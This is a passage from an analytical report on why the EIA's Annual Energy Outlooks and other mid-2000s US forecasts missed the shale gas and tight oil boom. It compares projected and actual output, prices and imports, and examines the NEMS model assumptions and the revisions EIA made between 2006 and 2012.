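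These rigid assumptions produced the study's most quoted number, the $1 trillion that the Council claimed Balanced Future would save consumers over twenty years. The Council published no calculation, but Costello and colleagues thought it had roughly multiplied the average price difference between the scenarios, $1.52 per million Btu, by consumption of about 26 Tcf a year, which gives around $800 billion in 2002 dollars over the twenty years. If supply and demand responded more to price, both the price difference and the savings would be smaller.

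The critics were right that gas would not stay above $5 for decades, but their reasoning would not have led them to predict the boom. They argued that high prices make costlier supplies worth developing, which stops prices from rising further. Their examples were LNG, coalbed methane, tight sands, Alaskan gas and restricted federal land, but not shale gas. A model corrected along their lines would have had more LNG import terminals than the Council's, and so would have been less accurate on that point. For output to double while the price fell below its 1990s level, the cost of supply itself had to drop, which was not the kind of response to price they described.

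Costello and colleagues' advice on timing has held up better, and it was sound whether or not anyone expected shale gas. They argued that the government should be slow to commit to expensive measures it could not undo, because opinions were changing so quickly. Between AEO2001 and AEO2006, EIA cut its projection of 2015 gas consumption by 18% and raised its projected price by 40%. In 1999 the Council wanted policies that encouraged people to use more gas, but in 2003 it wanted policies that would reduce demand.

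### Three editions of the Annual Energy Outlook

The table compares five projections for 2025, in order of publication except that AEO2004 comes first for ease of comparison with the later editions.

| For 2025 | AEO2004 | Reactive Path | Balanced Future | AEO2005 | AEO2006 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry gas output, Tcf | 24.0 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.8 | 21.2 | 39.3 |
| Gas consumption, Tcf | 31.4 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 27.0 | about 33 |
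| Net LNG imports, Tcf | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 4.1 | about −5.5 |
| Gas price, $ | 4.40 | 5 to 7 | 3 to 5 | 4.79 | 5.43 | about 2 |
| Alaska gas pipeline opens | 2018 | 2013 | 2013 | 2016 | 2015 | not built |

The AEO columns show reference cases. EIA's prices are wellhead prices, which producers receive before the gas enters a long-distance pipeline. They are per thousand cubic feet, in 2002, 2003 and 2004 dollars respectively. The Council's prices are Henry Hub prices per million Btu, in 2002 dollars. The actual Henry Hub price in 2025 was $3.5, or about $2 in the dollars of those years.

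EIA's projection of gas output in 2025 fell with each edition, from 24.0 to 21.8 to 21.2 Tcf, while Devon published its first horizontal results and dozens of companies followed it into the Barnett. EIA attributed the last cut entirely to offshore gas, because hurricanes Katrina and Rita had delayed drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and companies had found less there than expected. AEO2006 also lowered its projection of unconventional gas output for the years up to 2020, when shale gas in fact grew rapidly, because EIA expected higher prices to reduce demand.

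AEO2004's projection of US gas consumption in 2025 was much closer, only about 6% too low. The report projected that imports would supply almost a quarter of that gas, but the country now produces more than it uses and exports the surplus.

EIA's *Long-Run Energy Outlook Examines Impact of Alternative Crude Oil Price Trends* (2004), the announcement of AEO2005, projected the greatest dependence on imports of the group. It expected LNG imports to grow from 0.4 Tcf in 2003 to 6.4 Tcf in 2025, and net petroleum imports to rise from 56% of US demand to 68%. Crude output would reach 6.2 mb/d in 2009 and decline to 4.7 mb/d by 2025. A second case, based on futures prices, put oil at $35 a barrel in 2025 instead of about $30. The higher price raised projected US oil production by 6% and reduced the import share only to 66%.

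A year later EIA concluded that it had been wrong about oil prices and raised its projection for 2025 by $21, to $54 a barrel in 2004 dollars. The import share for 2025 dropped from 68% to 60%, because people would use less oil and domestic supply would be larger. The long decline in crude output remained. AEO2006 has it rising from 5.4 mb/d in 2004 to a peak of 5.9 mb/d, mostly thanks to deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico, and then falling to 4.6 mb/d in 2030. (EIA dates the peak to 2014 in one chapter and to 2010 in another.)

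In 2004 EIA also published a special study of restricted gas supply, with four cases that all had less supply than the AEO2004 reference case. One had no Alaska pipeline, one had less LNG, one had less unconventional gas, and the last combined all three. Gas prices in 2025 were $0.20 to $1.21 higher than in the reference case, and consumption was 0.7 to 4.5 Tcf lower.

### AEO2006, case by case

AEO2006 is the best edition to examine closely because EIA released it in December 2005, just before gas output began to climb, and its projections ran to 2030. Its side cases appear in EIA's *Increases in Natural Gas Use Are Moderated by High Prices*. The technology cases assume that oil and gas production technology improves 50% faster or slower than its historical rate. The price cases assume that oil and gas resources are 15% smaller or larger. Two cases vary the supply of LNG, and another allows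 drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska.

| AEO2006 case, values for 2030 | Dry gas output, Tcf | Actual output passed it in | Wellhead gas price, 2004 $ | Net LNG imports, Tcf | Crude output, mb/d | Net petroleum imports, mb/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow technology | 18.8 | 2007 | 6.36 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 17.7 |
| High LNG supply | 19.1 | 2007 | 5.35 | 9.6 | – | – |
| Reference | 20.8 | 2010 | 5.92 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 17.2 |
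| High price | 21.2 | 2010 | 7.71 | 1.9 | – | – |
| Low price | 21.4 | 2011 | 4.97 | 7.4 | – | – |
| Low LNG supply | 22.0 | 2011 | 6.36 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Rapid technology | 24.4 | 2014 | 5.20 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 16.7 |
| Arctic refuge drilling | – | – | – | – | 5.2 | – |
| Actual, 2026 (estimate) | 41 | | about 2 | −6.4 | 13.9 | −4.2 |

A dash means EIA's chapter gives no figure for that case. The table omits the economic growth cases, which vary demand but not the assumptions about oil and gas supply. The years in the third column come from EIA's revised annual series, which lists dry gas output as 19.3 Tcf in 2007, 21.3 in 2010, 22.9 in 2011, 24.2 in 2013 and 25.9 in 2014.

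By 2014, the United States was producing more gas than any of these cases had projected for 2030. The reference case was too low almost from the start. EIA projected 18.0 Tcf for 2007, and actual output was 7% higher. The excess grew to 15% in 2010, 33% in 2015 and 86% in 2025.

The United States remains a net importer of gas in all of these AEO2006 cases. In the rapid technology case, output is 17% higher than in the reference case, but the country still imports 4.4 Tcf by pipeline and as LNG. In the low price case, gas is cheaper because the United States has more of it in the ground, yet LNG imports rise by 3 Tcf and domestic output by only 0.6 Tcf. A planner who used that case in 2006 to prepare for cheap gas would naturally have concluded that the country should build more import terminals.

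Every case also projected prices that were far too high. The lowest projection for 2030 was $4.97, in 2004 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, the average annual price has been below that every year since 2009, even in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed it up.

In the reference case, expensive gas leads power companies to turn back to coal after about 2020. Coal's share of US electricity rises from 50% in 2004 to 57% in 2030, while gas's share falls to 17%. The actual shares in 2025 were about 17% for coal and 40% for gas.

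#### Crude oil

Most values in the crude column were below US output at the time, which was 5.2 mb/d in 2005. Output fell to 5.0 mb/d in 2008, its lowest level in the whole period, but never fell to the 4.9 mb/d of the rapid technology case. The highest value for any year is 6.2 mb/d, in 2020, in the Arctic refuge case. Actual output passed both that peak and the reference case's peak of 5.9 mb/d in 2012, when it averaged 6.5 mb/d. The refuge has still not produced any oil.

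In EIA's projections, opening the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling added 0.6 mb/d to US crude output in 2030, while speeding up technical progress by half nationwide for 25 years added 0.3 mb/d. Actual output grew by 1.6 mb/d in 2018 alone. EIA evidently saw access to land as a bigger uncertainty for US oil than technology, as did many people in Washington, where the fight over drilling in the refuge had been going on for decades.

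Unconventional oil has a large role in the high price case, in which crude costs almost $96 a barrel in 2030 and total US petroleum production reaches 10.3 mb/d, 20% more than in the reference case. The additional fuel includes 0.4 mb/d from oil shale (the kerogen-bearing rock of Colorado and Utah) and a large increase in liquid fuel made from coal, to 1.7 mb/d. The United States has not developed a commercial industry for either fuel. By 2018 it was producing more than 10.3 mb/d of crude alone, mostly from tight rock and at lower prices than the case assumed.

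Oil prices stayed closer to the projected range. US crude averaged $65 in 2025, or roughly $40 in 2004 dollars, above the low price case's $34 but below the reference case.

The largest error in barrels was in petroleum trade. For 2025, the reference case projected demand of 26.1 mb/d, with net imports covering 60% of it, or about 15.7 mb/d. The United States instead had net exports of 2.8 mb/d, so the projection was off by 18.5 mb/d. Lower demand accounts for 5.6 mb/d of the error, since Americans used only about 20.5 mb/d. The other 12.9 mb/d, or 70%, came from higher domestic supply.

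### How widely forecasters shared the expectation

Costello and colleagues plotted projections of gas prices and consumption in 2020 from fifteen outlooks: the Council's two scenarios, AEO2004, five forecasts that EIA had cited alongside it, and seven from the Stanford exercise. Projected consumption was similar in all of them. Fourteen had projected prices between $3 and $5 per million Btu (in 2002 dollars), and the Council's Reactive Path scenario had a price above $6. In the same dollars, the actual price in 2020 was about $1.50. The pandemic had reduced demand that year, but the price was also below $2 in 2019.

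The other comparison, *EIA AEO2006, AEO2004, NPC, and Other Recent Natural Gas Projections* (Benneche 2005), is a set of slides that an EIA analyst presented at a public meeting on the shortage report. It charts gas output in 2015 and 2025 in eleven outlooks, seven of them unnamed forecasts labeled A to G. The charts have no printed values, so exact numbers for those seven are not available. The vertical axis ends at 30 Tcf, however, so all eleven forecasts for 2025 were below that level, while actual output was 39.3 Tcf. Actual output in 2015 was 27 Tcf, which is within the axis range, so the axis limit alone doesn't show whether the forecasts for that year were too low.

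Together, the two comparisons show that the main American gas forecasts of 2003 to 2005, from government, industry and consultants, all put output in 2025 more than a fifth below the actual figure. They cover only forecasts of the US gas market. They don't show what the International Energy Agency, Shell's scenario planners or the US intelligence agencies expected, so they don't support the broader claim that "all scenarios" missed the boom.

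The fifteen outlooks were also not fully independent of one another. EIA's model appears twice in the first comparison, once as AEO2004 and once in the Stanford exercise. Federal agencies supplied or sponsored four of the seven models in that exercise, and EIA staff took part in the Council's study. Forecasters drew on the same government assessments of gas resources and the same drilling records, and they had all seen the rig count double in 2000 and 2001 with little increase in gas production.

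## Why the models could not produce a boom

NEMS included shale gas well before the boom. EIA first projected unconventional gas production from past drilling trends, but companies had only recently begun to produce much of this gas, so there was little trend to extend. The agency therefore added a submodule based on geology and engineering, with much of its data from the consulting firm Advanced Resources International. EIA's *Documentation of the Oil and Gas Supply Module (OGSM)* (2006) describes much of this gas as limited by technology rather than by the amount in the ground. This was correct, but no case in AEO2006 came close to projecting the boom.

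### From gas in the ground to yearly output

The submodule contains a list of plays, which are areas where geologists expect similar deposits in the same rock. For each play, EIA estimated how many wells companies could still drill and how much gas each would recover. The core of the Barnett Shale covered 1,555 square miles and had room for 12 wells per square mile, and companies had drilled 411 of those wells by 1996. EIA assumed that 95% of the rest would succeed and that each successful well would recover 1.385 Bcf:

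(1,555 × 12 − 411) × 0.95 × 1.385 Bcf = 24,011 Bcf, or about 24 Tcf

The submodule then calculates the profit from a typical well by taking the gas it would yield over 20 years, discounting it at 15% a year, multiplying it by the price, and subtracting the well's costs. If a play is profitable, companies in the model drill some of the remaining sites, and a larger share when profits are higher. EIA estimated this response from 91 yearly observations of individual shale plays. In 53 of them, companies had completed no successful wells, so the data held little information about how companies would behave during a boom.

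New wells add to proved reserves, the gas that companies are reasonably certain of recovering from known deposits. Output in the following year is then

Q = R × s × (1 + β × ΔP)

where R is reserves, s the share of reserves that normally flows in a year, ΔP the proportional change in price and β the strength of the response to price. For conventional fields, EIA did not let s change by more than 10% from one year to the next or rise above 30%. Another part of NEMS balances supply with demand and passes the resulting price back for the next round of drilling decisions.

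In principle, this chain of calculations can produce fast growth. If recovery per well rose enough or costs fell enough, more plays would become profitable and companies in the model would drill them. Whether that happened depended mostly on the inputs.

### The shale that EIA counted

EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2006* (2006) estimates that the lower 48 states held 83 Tcf of unproved shale gas at the start of 2004, or about two years of US gas output at the 2025 rate. The module documentation divides a slightly larger total among 13 plays, with about half of the gas in three plays that are all parts of the Barnett. EIA assumed 1.385 Bcf per core well in the Barnett, which was not pessimistic, since Givens and colleagues report slightly less, 1.25 Bcf, for vertical Barnett wells in the mid-2000s.

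Elsewhere the list reflected older drilling. It included four Appalachian shale plays, with wells that recover only 0.1 to 0.3 Bcf each, but not the Marcellus Shale in the same region. EIA assigned no shale gas to its Gulf Coast and Midcontinent regions, which contain the Haynesville, Eagle Ford and Fayetteville shales. Those three shales and the Marcellus were all major sources of gas within a decade.

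EIA had a way to add gas from places that nobody had properly assessed, which it called "hypothetical plays". In the reference and rapid technology cases, companies could start developing these plays in 2021, but only in certain Rocky Mountain basins that the Department of Energy had studied. For the rest of the country, EIA marked the starting date "not applicable".

EIA estimated that the United States had 1,304 Tcf of technically recoverable gas of all kinds. That was enough for the boom, since the country produced only about 600 Tcf from 2004 to 2025, but EIA placed just 6% of the gas in shale.

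### Technical progress by the calendar

At the historical rate of progress used in the reference case, drilling costs for conventional onshore wells fall by 0.89% a year. They fall by 0.45% a year in the slow technology case and 1.34% in the rapid one. After 25 years, drilling in the rapid case costs only 11% less than in the reference case.

For unconventional gas, EIA and its consultants divided progress into 11 groups of technologies and gave each group a yearly rate or a date of arrival. These are the main entries for shale:

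| Assumption for shale gas | Slow | Reference | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in recovery per well, from better fractures and better-matched techniques | 0.26% | 0.50% | 0.76% |
| Advanced wells, including horizontal ones, become available | – | 2016 | 2009 |
| Extra recovery per well from advanced wells | – | 20% | 30% |
| Extra recovery per well from "dramatically new recovery methods" | – | – | – |
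| Yearly fall in drilling and fracturing costs from targeted research | – | – | – |
| Drillers can fully identify the best 30% of a basin | 2100 | 2044 | 2031 |

A dash means that EIA marked the entry "not applicable". The first row adds together two groups that have the same rates.

If the yearly gains and the one-time gain from advanced wells multiply, recovery per shale well rises over 25 years by 36% in the reference case and 57% in the rapid case. If wells cost the same in both cases, the break-even price after 25 years is 13% lower in the rapid case than in the reference case. In the worked example of a Barnett well, slickwater fracturing alone cut the break-even price by about 40%, and Mitchell Energy developed the technique in only a few years.

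The 2016 date for advanced wells seems especially late because horizontal wells were already common in the Barnett, although EIA describes the entry as an improved version of such wells. The assumed gain of 20% was also cautious, even allowing for the higher cost of a horizontal well and the difference between initial rate and total recovery. Devon Energy's first horizontal wells had started at about three times the rate of Mitchell's vertical wells.

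EIA's model also included a category for breakthroughs, called "dramatically new recovery methods". In the rapid case, these methods raised recovery from coal seams by 45% and from tight sandstone by 15%, starting in 2019. The entry for shale was blank in all three cases.

### One change at a time

Only seven of the 31 side cases in AEO2006 change the assumptions about oil and gas supply. In the technology cases, EIA kept nearly everything else at reference values, including the assumptions about LNG. One side case combined improvements in appliances, factories, vehicles and power plants, but it did not include better drilling.

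Changing several assumptions together, by the amounts used in the favourable supply cases, would have widened the range of projections but not enough to include the boom. In 2030, gas output is 3.6 Tcf above the reference case with rapid technology, 0.6 Tcf above it in the low price case and 1.2 Tcf above it with low LNG supply. Adding all three increases to the reference case gives 26.2 Tcf, which actual output passed in 2015. The sum is crude, and the low price case depends on the plentiful LNG that the low LNG case removes.

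The changes to resources were even smaller. The low price case added 15% to shale gas resources, or 12.5 Tcf, which is about four months of total US gas output at the 2025 rate.

EIA's price cases also made oil and gas more or less abundant in the whole world, not just in the United States, which is why US gas output hardly changed in either case. When oil is expensive, other countries switch to gas, plants that turn gas into liquid fuel compete for supplies, and the price of LNG rises because some contracts tie it to crude. LNG is therefore expensive in the high-price case, when US gas is also scarce. In that case, Americans use 2.9 Tcf less gas in 2030 than in the reference case, and LNG imports are 2.5 Tcf lower. The smaller US resource makes drilling costlier, but the higher price encourages more of it. These two effects nearly cancel, and US output rises by 0.4 Tcf.

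In the low price case, US gas is cheaper to produce, but imports of cheap liquefied natural gas (LNG) also rise and meet most of a 4.2 Tcf increase in consumption. LNG imports could change because EIA recalculated them in each pass of the model from the price in the previous pass, but pipeline exports to Canada stayed fixed at 0.29 Tcf a year after 2006.

A price case of this kind could not have shown gas that was cheap in the United States and expensive elsewhere, the combination that later made LNG exports profitable.

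### The missing category in oil

EIA's table of gas resources has separate rows for tight sandstone, shale and coal seams, but its table of crude oil resources has no such rows. The oil table divides 124 billion barrels of unproved oil into undiscovered oil and "inferred reserves", the further oil expected from known fields. The figures for onshore fields in the lower 48 states come from US Geological Survey estimates of conventional oil. The drilling equations also have only two categories of oil well, shallow and deep.

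The model therefore did not represent tight oil separately. A dense formation that already had producing wells could contribute a little through proved and inferred reserves. The model assumed that technology raised the yield of exploratory drilling in known fields by 1% a year, or 2% in the rapid case, but did not improve the discovery of new fields in any of the three technology cases. This helps explain why rapid progress over 25 years added only 0.3 mb/d to projected crude output. By contrast, EIA entered 37 announced deepwater discoveries in the Gulf of Mexico by name, each with a size and a starting year.

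The documentation uses "unconventional oil" only for synthetic crude from oil shale. EIA took plant costs from a 1981 handbook on the Paraho project, an oil shale plant designed to produce 100,000 barrels a day, and assumed that those costs would fall by 1% a year. Construction could start in 2010 and would take five years. Companies could start a second plant five years after the first, with shorter waits for later ones. EIA set no limit on the resource, since about 400 billion barrels lay in rich rock. Even so, plants were profitable only in the high price case, where the first began producing in 2019. Coal-to-liquids plants, which make diesel fuel from coal, were in a separate refining module and appeared in both the reference case and the high price case.

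The gap in the oil model remained for some time. In EIA's *Documentation of the Oil and Gas Supply Module (OGSM)* (2007), synthetic crude is still the only unconventional oil. For AEO2008, the agency added oil recovered by injecting carbon dioxide into old fields, according to EIA's *Documentation of the Oil and Gas Supply Module*. EIA had begun to redesign several parts of NEMS in fiscal 2006 and proposed a new onshore oil and gas submodule. Five years later, Van Wagener and Mohan were still introducing it to outsiders in *Onshore Lower 48 Oil & Gas Supply Submodule (OLOGSS) Workshop* (2011). By 2014 the model included tight oil plays, and EIA's *Oil and Gas Supply Module of the National Energy Modeling System* (2014) reports new estimates of recovery per well for each county.

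### When drilling itself lowers the cost

The model also lacked a connection between how much companies drilled and how fast they improved. EIA calculated the cost of a conventional onshore well from an equation that, without a correction for errors that carry over from year to year, is

cost = exp(b₀ + b₁ × depth + b₂ × wells / rigs + b₃ × year)

The last term, which stands for technology, depends only on the date, so technology improves at the same pace whether companies drill a hundred wells or ten thousand. The number of wells also appears in the equation, but it raises the cost, because rigs become scarce when many companies drill at once. That effect is real and often strong in the short run. For shale, most of the improvements in the table above also depend on the date. But in the Barnett, companies found cheaper methods largely by drilling and fracturing wells and comparing the results.

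Suppose, purely for illustration, that the cost of a well falls by 1% a year. After 25 years, it is 0.99²⁵, or 78%, of its original level. If the cost falls by 1.5% a year instead, it is 0.985²⁵, or 69%, of its original level, which makes the final well about 12% cheaper than at the slower rate. Neither rate comes from NEMS or field data.

Now suppose that cost depends on experience, and that each doubling of the total number of wells ever drilled cuts it by 20%. Suppose also that companies drill more as wells get cheaper, so that halving the cost quadruples the number of wells drilled each year, while the price of gas stays the same. More drilling then lowers the cost, which leads to more drilling. Relative to its starting level, the cost after t years is

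C(t) / C(0) = [1 + (1 − 2b) × k × t]^(−b / (1 − 2b))

where b is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, and k is the initial number of wells per year divided by the number drilled so far. The table applies this to two fields where companies start by drilling 250 wells a year. The old field already has 5,000 wells (k = 0.05), and the new one has 1,000 (k = 0.25).

| Cost of a well, start = 100 | Falls 1% a year | Falls 1.5% a year | Loop, old field | Loop, new field |
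|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 95 | 93 | 93 | 72 |
| After 10 years | 90 | 86 | 86 | 56 |
| After 15 years | 86 | 80 | 81 | 46 |
| After 25 years | 78 | 69 | 72 | 35 |
| Yearly drilling after 25 years, start = 1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 8.3 |

The last row uses the same response of drilling to cost in every column.

In the old field, the loop is almost indistinguishable from a steady decline of 1.3% a year. An analyst with data only from old fields could fit a time trend well and have no reason to suspect anything else. In the new field, the same rule cuts costs by 28% within five years, because the first few doublings come quickly. Learning alone does not explain the whole difference, since the cost would end at 53 instead of 35 if companies in the new field kept drilling 250 wells a year.

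Real fields would not follow the last column for 25 years, because the price would fall as output grew, companies would use up their best sites, and rigs would run short, as in EIA's equation. The loop also makes progress look more automatic than it is. Mitchell drilled in the Barnett for more than fifteen years before finding slickwater. A learning curve can describe the average effect of such discoveries but can't predict when one will come.

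### The modelers' reply

EIA could answer that it never meant the side cases to show everything that might happen. It says it created the two technology cases "to assess the sensitivity of the projections" to the assumed rate of progress. Changing one thing at a time by a round number suits that purpose, because readers can see what caused the difference. The agency also warned users of AEO2006 that its projections were "business-as-usual trend estimates, given known technology", in a passage that Atomic Insights' *Annual Energy Outlook 2006 from the US Energy Information Agency* reprints.

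It is harder to say what EIA should have used instead, because analysts have no data on a breakthrough they only imagine. In 2006 they could have imagined cheap gas from shale, but also from coal seams or from frozen methane under the seabed, and they had no obvious way to estimate how cheap it would be or how soon it would come. With oil shale, EIA did take the risk of modeling a technology that had no commercial industry, and the industry never appeared.

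This is a fairly strong defence of the reference case but a weaker one of such narrow side cases, because EIA could have widened them without imagining any particular breakthrough. Its own earlier projections gave it evidence for doing so. EIA's *Impact of Unconventional Gas Technology in the Annual Energy Outlook 2000* projected that unconventional gas output would reach about 7.5 Tcf a year over the next two decades. AEO2006 lists output of 7.5 Tcf for 2004. Some of the difference may come from changes in which wells EIA counted as unconventional, but on these figures the growth it had expected to take twenty years took about five. The AEO2006 reference case then added only another 2 Tcf by 2030.

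## The gas surge and the yearly revisions, 2006 to 2012

AEO2006 projected in its reference case that US gas output would reach 19.6 Tcf in 2013. Actual output that year was 24.3 Tcf, about half of it from shale. EIA published a new projection for 2013 every year in between, and the next four were all further off than the one in AEO2006.

### From the Barnett to the Marcellus

Shale gas output grew by 17% a year from 2000 to 2006, mostly in the Barnett, and by 48% a year from 2006 to 2010, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2011* (2011). By 2006, companies had seen enough good Barnett wells, at high enough gas prices, to try the same methods elsewhere. EIA's *Review of Emerging Resources* (2011) says early results from the Fayetteville Shale in Arkansas gave companies the confidence to move on to other shales.

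Shale gas development in the Marcellus, in Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, began with an unsuccessful well that Range Resources, an independent gas company, drilled to a deeper sandstone in 2003. The company's geologists noticed that the Marcellus Shale higher up the same hole resembled the Barnett, and in late 2004 Range fractured it using Barnett methods. Companies drilled four Marcellus wells in Pennsylvania in 2005 and 1,446 in 2010.

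| Shale gas output, Tcf | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett (Texas) | 0.99 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.92 |
| Haynesville (Louisiana, Texas) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 1.45 |
| Fayetteville (Arkansas) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Marcellus (mainly Pennsylvania) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Woodford (Oklahoma) | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Antrim (Michigan) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
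| Other | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| All shale | 1.29 | 2.12 | 3.11 | 5.34 |
| As a share of US dry gas output | 7% | 10% | 15% | 25% |

The figures for 2008 to 2010 come from EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil, Natural Gas, and Natural Gas Liquids Proved Reserves, 2010* (2012). The 2007 figures are state totals from EIA (2012), which are close to field totals because one field dominated shale output in each state. The shares are slightly too high because the underlying survey measures gas before processing plants remove the liquids.

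About three-quarters of the growth between 2007 and 2010 came from the Haynesville, Fayetteville, Marcellus and Woodford. EIA had assigned no gas to these four fields in AEO2006, so even a perfect model of the Barnett would have missed most of the increase. The leading field also kept changing. The Haynesville produced almost nothing in 2008 but overtook the Barnett in February 2011, according to EIA's *Haynesville surpasses Barnett as the Nation's leading shale play* (2011). The Marcellus passed the Haynesville in September 2012. By 2013 Pennsylvania was producing 8 Bcf/d of shale gas, or 2.9 Tcf a year, almost all of it from the Marcellus.

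People who followed the industry closely were surprised too. In 2010, Oil & Gas Journal's *A current view of the top 5 US gas shales* gave a good chance that the Marcellus, Haynesville, Fayetteville, Woodford and Barnett would together supply more than 19% of US gas by 2012. Based on the figures above, they already supplied nearly 24% in 2010.

### The price fall

The average Henry Hub price fell from $8.86 per thousand cubic feet in 2008 to $3.96 in 2009. The recession caused much of the initial drop by reducing demand from factories and power plants just as output was rising. Production levelled off between October 2008 and September 2009, which EIA attributes to the recession and the falling price.

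Gas stayed cheap even after the economy began to recover, which the recession cannot explain. The Henry Hub price on the first day of each month averaged $4.39 per million Btu in 2010 and $4.15 in 2011, and by December 2011 the monthly average had fallen to $3.17. EIA attributed this to rising inventories and continued growth in output, mainly from shale.

Low prices eventually reduced drilling in fields that yielded little besides gas, and companies moved their rigs to areas where wells also produced oil or valuable liquids such as propane. In 2012 the Barnett and Haynesville together lost 20.7 Tcf of proved reserves, because EIA counts only gas that is profitable to produce at current prices. In 2013 output fell by 27% in the Haynesville and by 9% in the Barnett. National output still rose slightly that year because the Marcellus kept growing.

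### Eight projections for 2013

EIA's *Natural Gas Production, Projected vs. Actual* compares the reference cases of past outlooks with actual output up to 2013. The table below uses those figures, with changes calculated by subtraction.

| Edition | First year projected | Projection for that year, Tcf | Projection for 2013, Tcf | Error for 2013 | Projected change from first year to 2013, Tcf | Actual change, Tcf |
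|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEO2006 | 2005 | 18.14 | 19.59 | −19.3% | +1.45 | +6.23 |
| AEO2007 | 2006 | 18.57 | 19.30 | −20.5% | +0.73 | +5.78 |
| AEO2008 | 2007 | 19.00 | 19.41 | −20.1% | +0.41 | +5.01 |
| AEO2009 | 2008 | 20.48 | 19.45 | −19.9% | −1.03 | +4.12 |
| AEO2010 | 2009 | 20.60 | 18.90 | −22.2% | −1.70 | +3.66 |
| AEO2011 | 2010 | 21.28 | 21.73 | −10.5% | +0.45 | +2.96 |
| AEO2012 | 2011 | 22.95 | 22.76 | −6.3% | −0.19 | +1.38 |
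| AEO2013 | 2012 | 23.91 | 24.00 | −1.2% | +0.09 | +0.22 |

EIA's figure for gas production in the first year of each outlook was never more than 1.6% off, but in every edition it expected output to stay roughly flat or decline from there. The fastest growth it projected was less than 0.2 Tcf a year, while actual growth from 2005 to 2013 averaged almost 0.8 Tcf a year. Much of the improvement after AEO2010 came from starting at a higher level with fewer years left to project. The projection for 2013 was 2.8 Tcf higher in AEO2011 than in AEO2010. Of that increase, 1.3 Tcf came from a higher estimate for 2010 and 1.5 Tcf from a better projection of the change over the next three years.

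The 2013 errors make the middle editions look more accurate than they were, because 2013 was only four years past the first projected year in AEO2010 but eight years past it in AEO2006. Four years past each edition's first projected year, the projections were 10% too low in AEO2006, 9% in AEO2007, 16% in AEO2008, 19% in AEO2009 and 22% in AEO2010, so they were getting worse even as the evidence for shale improved.

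In AEO2000, EIA projected 23.8 Tcf for 2013, less than 2% below the actual figure and closer than in any of the next twelve editions. This was mostly luck, since the same projection was 9% too high for 2005. EIA had expected steady growth from existing sources, and it lowered its projections when that growth did not appear. By AEO2006, its projection for 2013 was well below the level that production would reach with the growth of shale gas.

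The International Energy Agency, which advises the governments of oil-importing countries, made a similar projection. In the reference scenario of its *World Energy Outlook 2008*, US gas output falls by 0.1% a year from 2006 to 2030. Output instead grew by 69% between 2006 and 2019, or about 4% a year.

### Why AEO2010 did worse than AEO2006

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2010* (2010) attributes the expected decline mostly to demand. US electricity generation had fallen in both 2008 and 2009, the first back-to-back drop in sixty years of data, and EIA expected demand to recover slowly. Renewable power was growing quickly, and companies were about to finish a number of coal plants, so power companies would have little use for more gas in the next few years.

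The latest production data supported the same conclusion. EIA released the AEO2010 reference case in December 2009, just after the year in which gas output had levelled off. The gas price had also more than halved, and companies in EIA's model drill less when wells are less profitable. An analyst with that model and those data could easily conclude that the surge of 2007 and 2008 had been a response to high prices and was now over.

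The weakness in this reasoning was the cost of producing shale gas. If companies could make money at $4, a low price would not stop them from producing for long, and it would encourage power companies to run gas plants more and coal plants less. Both happened. Looking back in 2026, EIA notes that gas consumption exceeded its projections in most years and that cheap shale gas displaced coal in power generation.

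EIA was probably right that gas output from older sources would decline. Annual output of all gas other than shale was roughly 5 Tcf lower in 2013 than in 2009, while shale output was almost 9 Tcf higher. These figures are rough because EIA measured shale output somewhat differently in the two years. The AEO2010 reference case projected that annual shale output would grow to only 6 Tcf in 2035. Companies produced 5.3 Tcf of shale gas in 2010, the year EIA published the full outlook.

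Even the starting point for shale seems to have been too low. AEO2010 has shale supplying 6% of US gas consumption in 2008, or about 1.4 Tcf, while the survey of operators gives 2.1 Tcf. Such an error hardly shows in national output, because an overestimate of another source can offset it. It matters more for a source growing at almost 50% a year, because it is equivalent to being a year behind.

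Other staff at EIA were already describing a major change. The agency published its annual count of gas reserves in late October 2009. *"Remarkable" Natural Gas* (Van Ryan, 2009), a post for the oil industry's main lobby group, quotes EIA's head, Richard Newell, on the "technological shift" from conventional reserves to shale. Proved shale reserves had grown by 51% in a year. Total gas reserves were the highest since the series began in 1977, according to Scientific American's *Natural Gas Reserves Go Up As Oil Reserves Go Down*. The reserve figures probably came too late to affect the AEO2010 reference case, which EIA released about six weeks later.

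The long-range projections in AEO2010 had changed more than the one for 2013. EIA called the growth of shale gas "one of the most dynamic stories in U.S. energy markets" and no longer expected large imports. It projected net LNG imports of only 0.8 Tcf in 2035, compared with 4.4 Tcf in 2030 in AEO2006. But AEO2010 still projected that an Alaska gas pipeline would open in 2023 and that the Henry Hub price would rise to $8.88 per million Btu in 2035, in 2008 dollars. The actual price in 2025 was a little over $2 in the same dollars.

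EIA also ran the model with no new shale wells after 2009 to test how much shale mattered. Total gas output in 2035 was 19.1 Tcf, 18% below the reference case. In another case, with twice as many possible wells in each shale, output in 2035 was 25.9 Tcf, a level the country reached in 2014. EIA described these cases as "likely to be extremes". In May 2010 its deputy head, Gruenspecht (2010), told a workshop for the electric power industry that there was considerable uncertainty about shale and that it had a large effect on projections of gas output, imports and prices.

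### What changed EIA's view

EIA had represented shale gas separately in NEMS since the mid-1990s, and the main change in AEO2011 was a higher estimate of how much gas the shales held. EIA's estimate of unproved shale gas rose from 83 Tcf in AEO2006 to 347 Tcf in AEO2010 and 827 Tcf in AEO2011. Later editions added a separate category for tight oil, which had been missing.

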